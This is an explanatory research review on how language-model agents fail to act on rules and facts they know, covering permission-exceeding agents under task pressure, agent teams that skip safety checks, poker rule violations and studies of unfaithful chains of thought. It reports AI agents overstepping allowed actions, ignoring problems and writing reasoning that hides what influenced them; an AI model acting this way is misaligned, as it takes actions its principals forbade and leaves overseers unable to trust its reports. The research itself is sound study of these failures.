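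It is also unclear why an agent treats a routine instruction as permission. It may have misread the instruction, or it may have set the rule aside and found a justification. Researchers could test this by running the same task many times with the instruction reworded, or with the pressure to finish removed.

OpenAI used the Hugging Face incident to build a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is allowed to do. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a summary of OpenAI's figures, gives a rate of 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards and 0.0% for GPT-6 Astra. The drop suggests that training can largely remove the behaviour in situations like those in the test. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations, especially if OpenAI trained the newer model with this kind of failure in mind.

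### Teams of agents

Many companies now give large jobs to several agents at once. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) found that teams can act less safely than a single agent, even though one agent could catch another's mistake, much as majority voting catches errors in long calculations. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored a problem or passed it on.

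Voting works because each copy of the model does the whole step independently. When a team of agents divides up the work, each agent can leave the checking to another, and then nobody does it. This can happen even if every agent understands the rule and is willing to put it ahead of the goal.

Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. The two measures that helped probably did so by making the check part of an agent's assigned job. That would fit the result in *Unfinished-Bench* that models broke far fewer rules when the rule came with the task than when they had to find it in a document.

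## Studies that compare what a model knows with what it does

An agent that makes a forbidden change may have misread the rule, misapplied it or disregarded it, and the change looks the same in all three cases. Researchers can narrow down the cause by asking a model both what the facts and rules are in a given situation and what to do next. A model's knowing-doing gap is how much more often it gives the right rule, fact or conclusion when asked than it acts on it.

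### Right facts, wrong action

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested both what a model knows and what it does in 19,663 situations, taken from household simulations, text games, web browsing, coding and τ²-bench's customer-service tasks. In each situation, the model saw the goal and the actions so far with their results, and had to choose the next action from a list of every possible one. In separate requests, it answered factual questions, such as whether the last action had worked or what the agent was carrying. No request contained the answer to another, so answering the factual questions correctly couldn't help the model choose an action.

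Seventeen of the 18 systems, including the commercial product JEV, were fast systems that pick from a list without writing any reasoning. GPT-6.1, which reasons first, served as a comparison. The table shows results for four systems as shares of all situations.

| System | Facts right, action right | Facts right, action wrong | A fact wrong, action right | A fact wrong, action wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
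| GPT-6.1 | 84.4% | 9.9% | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 73.5% | 15.3% | 7.6% | 3.6% |
| JEV | 66.0% | 17.3% | 10.4% | 6.4% |
| Kev-9B | 41.6% | 18.4% | 21.0% | 19.0% |

JEV chose wrongly in 23.7% of situations. In 73% of those cases (17.3% of all situations), it had every fact right. Among the six most accurate systems, the share of errors made with every fact right ranged from 73% to 85%, and GPT-6.1 had the highest.

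The 85% figure makes GPT-6.1 look worse than it is. The model got every fact right in 94% of situations, so about 94% of its errors would have followed a correct reading even if misreading had no effect on its choices. The share of errors that follow a correct reading rises with accuracy largely because better models misread less. Comparing error rates with and without a misreading is more informative. GPT-6.1 chose wrongly in about 10% of the situations where it had the facts right and 30% of those where it had one wrong, so knowing the facts helped a lot but didn't guarantee the right action.

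The scoring overstated how often GPT-6.1 made errors. Li and colleagues checked choices that were marked wrong even though the model had the facts right, and found that 34%, 64% and 96% of them were as good as the official answer in three simulators. In customer-service tasks where the answer key called for an action, usually a change the customer had just confirmed, GPT-6.1 replied to the customer instead 17% of the time, and the scoring counted this caution as a mistake.

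Other errors were real, and different systems made them in the same situations. In 141 situations, all 14 of the reasonably accurate fast systems got every fact right but still chose wrongly. If their errors had been unrelated, there would have been no such situations. GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 40% of the 141.

Li and colleagues also changed one field in a customer's record so that the policy required a different action. JEV, Gemma-4-31B and two other models answered every factual question about the edited records correctly, but they switched to the new action in only 22% to 57% of 83 cases. The best system, Eikos-27B, switched in 72%. In a text game with altered cooking rules, however, strong systems followed the rules at least 90% of the time. This may be because they were told that the game's rules were unusual, while nothing drew attention to the edited field.

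### When the facts settle the action

If a model answers questions about a case correctly but then takes the wrong action, it has failed to use the facts only if those facts determine the right action. Suppose a tester asks an airline agent whether a booking is basic economy and whether the customer bought it in the last 24 hours, and both answers are yes. The agent should cancel the booking if the customer has agreed to that, and ask her if she hasn't. The tester didn't ask whether she has agreed, so the agent could answer both questions correctly and still not know which action to take.

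Li and colleagues therefore group all the situations that have the same correct answers. The questions are sufficient if each group has at least one action that is right in all its situations. Comparing two situations at a time isn't enough. If the right actions are "wait" or "ask" in one situation, "ask" or "cancel" in another, and "wait" or "cancel" in a third, any two share a right action, but no action is right in all three.

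The study used 1,200 generated situations that pass this test. Each has four rules in a fixed order, and the model must apply the first one whose condition holds, or take a default action if none does. Each situation's history establishes eight yes-or-no facts, only four of which matter to the rules. The table shows how often five systems chose the right action.

| System | Given the history | Given only a list of the facts | Given the history and its own answers about the facts |
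|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 79% | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 80% | 99% | 96% |
| Vega-27B | 69% | 92% | 89% |
| SimpleJev-27B | 55% | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-6.1 | 93% | 100% | 93% |

JEV and Qwen3.8-27B could find the facts in the history and could apply the rules to a list of facts, but they had trouble doing both at once. Giving them their own earlier answers closed most of the gap, even though those answers contained only information already in the history.

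Having a program make the final choice worked even better. Li and colleagues' program took the model's factual answers, went through the rules in order and chose the first that applied. It was right 99.6% of the time with JEV's answers and always right with those of a model called Clef, which had been right only about 59% of the time when working from the history.

JEV's mistakes show why this worked. In 125 of the 251, it skipped a rule that applied and used a later one. In another 103, it acted on a true fact that no rule mentioned, and in the other 23 it took the default action although a rule applied. A program that checks the rules in order can't make these mistakes, but it also can't correct a misread fact. Misreading caused most of GPT-6.1's errors here, which is why GPT-6.1's own answers didn't help it.

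This remedy works only if someone has written the rules down. When Li and colleagues retested the systems on 2,783 of the original situations and supplied the correct answers to the factual questions, accuracy rose by at most about seven percentage points for all but two systems. In the household tasks, JEV often lacked a plan. Giving it the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object, raised its accuracy by 16 points, while giving it a list of useful facts raised it by five.

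JEV named the right sub-goal in only 67% of household situations. But in 37% of its errors there, it chose an action that didn't fit the facts and the sub-goal, even though it identified both correctly when asked separately. Extra facts could also lower accuracy. When one needed object was in view and another was missing, a list of unsearched places led Gemma-4-31B to search those places instead of fetching the visible object, and its accuracy fell from 66% to 34%.

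### A poker hand

The fast systems leave no written reasoning to examine. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models write out each step of their decisions in Texas Hold'em poker so he could check whether each followed from the one before.

The decisions depend on two numbers. Equity is roughly the player's chance of winning the hand. Pot odds are the cost of staying in divided by what the pot will then hold. If the pot has 50 chips and staying in costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167, so a player who wins more than about one time in six makes money by staying in.

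In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned as follows:

1. Its equity was 0.42 and the pot odds were 0.167.
2. The rule was to fold if equity is below the pot odds, to raise if equity exceeds the pot odds by more than 0.05, and otherwise to call, which means paying to stay in without raising.
3. Its decision was to call.

The threshold for raising was 0.167 + 0.05, or 0.217, and 0.42 is well above it. The model had written out the rule and the numbers, from which "raise" follows by modus ponens, but it wrote that the hand's "marginal strength" didn't justify raising.

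In Wang's tests, models almost always took the action they had decided on. When they marked their decision with a label, their action differed from it 0.7% of the time for Haiku, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and under 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A cruder method, which searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", had reported mismatches of 26% for Haiku and 22% for Gemini. Those figures were too high because reasoning such as "I could call here, but raising is stronger" mentions two actions, and the program often picked the wrong one.

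The gap was between Haiku's reasoning and its decisions. In 1,928 decisions with complete working, Haiku broke the rule it had just stated 218 times, and all but one of these mistakes (99.5%) were on the cautious side. Wang argues that a model that couldn't compare two numbers would err in both directions. The size of the mistakes supports his argument, because equity was on average 0.19 above the threshold for raising. Their direction is weaker evidence, because when the rule requires a raise, every way of breaking it is cautious. The rule requires a raise with almost any hand when staying in costs nothing, since the pot odds are then zero. Without knowing how often the rule required a raise, it is hard to say how surprising the 99.5% is.

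Wang then told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without commenting on the quality of the hand. In a direct comparison, this instruction cut the share of decisions that broke the rule from 13.9% to 6.8%, so Haiku could apply the rule in many of the cases where it otherwise didn't.

Some of Haiku's cautious decisions may have been better poker than the rule's. Wang chose a crude rule as a fixed reference, and a good player would often call where it requires a raise. The decisions were still failures to follow the rule, and a bank would object if its agent departed from its lending rules in this way, even if its decisions were better.

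DeepSeek-Reasoner broke its stated rule in 3% of decisions, compared with 11% for Haiku. DeepSeek-Reasoner's mistakes came mostly from poor estimates of equity and from close calls.

### Buttons and walls

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between what a model knows and what it does. They gave Gemma2 27B a row of buttons that gave random rewards with different averages, and 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible. A player who always presses the best button so far may never find a better one. A standard method called UCB avoids this by scoring each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons the player has tried less. The player presses the button with the highest score.

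The model had to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button 87% of the time. Even when it had done so, it pressed that button in only 21% of cases, and in 58% it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 64%.)

Making Gemma2 27B try every button at the start helped most, and it then did almost as well as UCB. So the model could use information about the buttons but tended not to gather it on its own. Schmied and colleagues also trained two smaller Gemma2 models by rewarding them for their results. Both then explored more and had lower losses, though the 2B model still left many buttons untried.

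*PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the measurement with three buttons on a small model trained to read research papers. When its reasoning was right, it pressed the right button 50% of the time, compared with 42% for an ordinary model of the same size. Neither figure is impressive, since random presses would be right a third of the time. The trained model's reasoning was right in only 16.5% of steps, so faulty reasoning was a bigger problem than failure to act on correct reasoning.

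Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, also examined the internals of the model, gpt-oss-20b, which had to cross a small grid, pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. In three examples, the model correctly reported the direction of a wall and then walked into it. These examples show that this can happen, but not that it is common.

Okcu and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the agent's position, and whether it had the key, from the model's internal activity, so they could measure the gap more generally. They also estimated how much the model valued each position from the moves it made. The belief-action gap is the value the agent gives up by not making the best move given what it appears to believe. Suppose the classifier puts an 80% chance on the agent being next to the key. If the agent is next to the key, moving right is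 worth 10 and moving up is worth 4. If it isn't, moving right is worth 0 and moving up is worth 5. Moving right is then worth 8 on average and moving up 4.2, so an agent that moves up has a gap of 3.8.

Over 3,194 moves, the average gap was 0.47 when the model had to answer at once and 0.27 after it had reasoned. The classifiers read its position less accurately after the reasoning, so better knowledge of the grid doesn't seem to explain the improvement. These measurements are rough, however. In situations that Okcu and colleagues had held back for testing, the estimated values predicted only 45% of the model's moves after reasoning. They also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so part of the drop may come from a change in how the gap was measured.

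### Whether written reasoning shows how a model decided

Wang's method can show that a decision contradicts the model's written reasoning, but not that the reasoning produced the decision. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what led to the answer, and they have tested this by tracing a model's internal activity, planting hints and editing the text.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing anything down. One path through the network estimates the sum while another works out its last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It presumably learned that explanation from people's writing and learned to add in some other way. The model gave the explanation after the answer, so the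 explanation couldn't have helped produce the answer.

The steps a model writes before it answers do not always reflect how it reached the answer. When a model found the square root of 0.64, Anthropic could see it computing the square root of 64 as an intermediate step. When the model had to find the cosine of a large number, its written steps sometimes described a calculation that Anthropic found no trace of inside the network. If the prompt suggested an answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from that answer and made up steps that led to it. Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of what the network computes, so a missing trace is weaker evidence than a visible one.

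Researchers can test on a larger scale by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B, and picking out the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites an earlier study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 openly available reasoning models and found rates from 40% to 90%, so the low figures don't hold for reasoning models in general. The rates depended more on a model's family and training than on its size.

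The figures also depend on how the cases are classified and which text the tester reads. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 13 points apart. A keyword search found a mention of the clue in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their visible answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this difference in more detail. The 87.5% figure may overstate how often the models admit that the clue mattered, because a keyword can appear without such an admission. The lower figure is the relevant one for a customer who sees only the answer.

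These tests measure whether a model reports an influence. Researchers have to change the reasoning text to find out whether it affects the answer. Okcu and colleagues took the reasoning from one position in the grid and attached it to another, where the model had made a different move. The model then gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that matched the inserted reasoning, and 13% to 17% to its original move. Adding one sentence that recommended the model's second choice also changed its move in most cases. Direct edits to the model's internal activity had much less effect. Edits intended to produce a particular move worked 3.6% of the time, no more often than random edits.

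von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They damaged the reasoning of nine open models on problems that all of them could solve, by inserting wrong steps, false facts, random characters or paragraphs from Wikipedia. The models nearly always recovered and reached the right answer. This could mean that they ignored the text and used some other route. More likely, they noticed the damage, because they wrote expressions of doubt such as "wait", and random or misleading text could make their reasoning more than three times as long. Paraphrasing the reasoning, which left its content intact but removed many of these expressions, lowered their accuracy.

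The two results are compatible because Okcu and colleagues forced the model to choose a move immediately after the inserted sentence, while von Recum and colleagues let the models keep reasoning. A misleading sentence can strongly affect a model that must act at once but have almost no effect if the model has time to check.

The text often influences what a model does, but it may leave out other influences, and not all of it is needed. In the grid, the model's preferred move had typically settled by the halfway point of its reasoning, so what looks like weighing options in the second half often comes after the model has chosen.

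### Five explanations and their remedies

A model might fail to act on a rule for any of at least five reasons, and a different remedy should work for each.

| Explanation | Remedy that should work | A result that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The ability is missing | Training, or a tool that does the work | GPT-6.1 misread facts in the ordered-rule test, and its own answers did not help |
| The model has the ability but doesn't call on it | A reminder | Llama 3.1 8B predicted people's behaviour better after a reminder about their beliefs |
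| A habit overrides the rule | Forbidding the habit or removing what triggers it | Haiku broke its poker rule half as often when told to apply it mechanically |
| The conclusion isn't connected to the action | Giving the model its own conclusions, or having a program act on them | JEV rose from 79% to 97% with its own answers, and a program got 99.6% from them |
| Another goal outweighs the rule | Removing that goal, or stating which comes first | Agents broke more rules under pressure to finish a task |

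*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on short stories in which someone lacks a fact that the reader has. For example, a shopper picks up a carton of milk that has gone sour, with no sign of it on the outside. The questions are whether she knows the milk is sour, and whether she will buy it or complain. The model was right about what people knew 99.4% of the time, but about what they would do only 28.9% of the time. With a reminder, the second figure rose to 63.2%.

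The model may have had an ability it wasn't using, but habit is at least part of the explanation. The questions had two options, so guessing would score 50%. The model scored only 29%, so something was pulling it towards the wrong answer, probably a habit of predicting what a person who knew about the milk would do. Its score of 63% with the reminder is not far above guessing, so the reminder may have weakened the habit without giving the model a dependable way to apply what it knew.

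Training the model briefly on a related question, together with the reminder, raised its score to 69.7%. Showing it an answered question instead raised its score on predictions to 66% but lowered its score on judging whether people's actions were reasonable from 26% to 14%. Saxena and colleagues point out that an improvement doesn't prove that the model already had the knowledge, because the remedy may have supplied some of it. A failed remedy also doesn't prove that the ability is missing, since another might have worked.

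The same caution applies to poker. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically both forbids hedging and implies that following the rule matters more than playing well, so it would address either a habit of hedging or a competing goal. A further test could keep the numbers and the rule but remove the poker, for instance by telling the model to press a green button if one reading exceeds another by more than 0.05. If Haiku then followed the rule every time, its earlier errors came from what it had learned about poker. If it still broke the rule, neither hedging about hands nor the goal of winning could be the reason.

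The evidence for a missing connection between what a model knows and what it does is strongest in Li and colleagues' generated situations, because JEV had every fact it needed and could apply the rules when those facts were listed. Even there, distracting facts caused many of the errors. Removing them raised Clef's accuracy by 33 points and JEV's by eight. Clef seems to have had trouble ignoring irrelevant cues, while JEV mostly had trouble combining scattered facts. The same kind of error can therefore have different causes in different models, so a company that wants to fix one should test the remedies on its own system before choosing.

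Some remedies work whatever the cause. For example, a program can apply the rules to the model's factual answers, so that the model's habits, distractions and competing goals can't affect the final step. This requires explicit rules, correct answers and someone who knows which questions to ask. Choosing the questions can be hard. In Li and colleagues' household tasks, correct answers to dozens of questions about the scene weren't enough for JEV to determine the next action.

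### Whether the gap is built into the architecture

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, argues that the gap between what models know and what they do comes from the design of language models. If so, reminders and training could only hide it. He describes how Claude Sonnet 4 said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, yet correctly explained how to compare decimals, using 9.90 and 9.11 as an example and getting the right result.

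Zhang gives three reasons for the gap between what a model knows and what it does. First, a model's representation of a token such as "9.11" blends all the contexts in which it has appeared, including dates and software versions, and this interferes with its meaning as a number. Second, the small networks inside each layer can't do exact arithmetic for every input, so they approximate it with patterns. Third, a model trained to predict text learns to imitate descriptions of a method and examples of its use separately, so nothing forces the two to agree. He concludes that the gap will persist in larger models until the architecture changes.

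The last of these reasons plausibly explains how the gap arises, and it fits Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another. But the gap may not be permanent. In Li and colleagues' ordered-rule test, Gemma-4-31B chose the right action from the history 99% of the time and had almost no gap, while JEV and Qwen3.8-27B had gaps of about 20 points. Gemma's design is not radically different from Qwen's. Wang's results also support this, since DeepSeek-Reasoner rarely misapplied a rule that Haiku often misapplied.

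If the architecture caused the gap between what models know and what they do, remedies that leave it unchanged also shouldn't work as well as they do. A sentence in the prompt halved Haiku's violations, and rewards for good results made Schmied and colleagues' models explore more. Zhang's argument about exact arithmetic is mostly about what a network can do in a single pass. The theory of chains of thought shows that a model that writes out its steps isn't restricted in this way.

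Zhang anticipates part of this reply. He thinks written reasoning and tools compensate for the limitation without removing it, and he analyzes only models that work without them. He may be right about a single pass through the network. But most agents now reason and use tools, so his argument is of little help in predicting how large their gap will be. His evidence comes mainly from older models, such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, and includes two-dimensional maps of their internal activity, which he acknowledges may miss relevant structure.

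His argument explains why asking a model to describe a method is a poor test of whether it will use that method. Claude Sonnet 4 could have explained how to compare decimals, but a shop that relied on it to compare prices would still have charged some customers the wrong amount.
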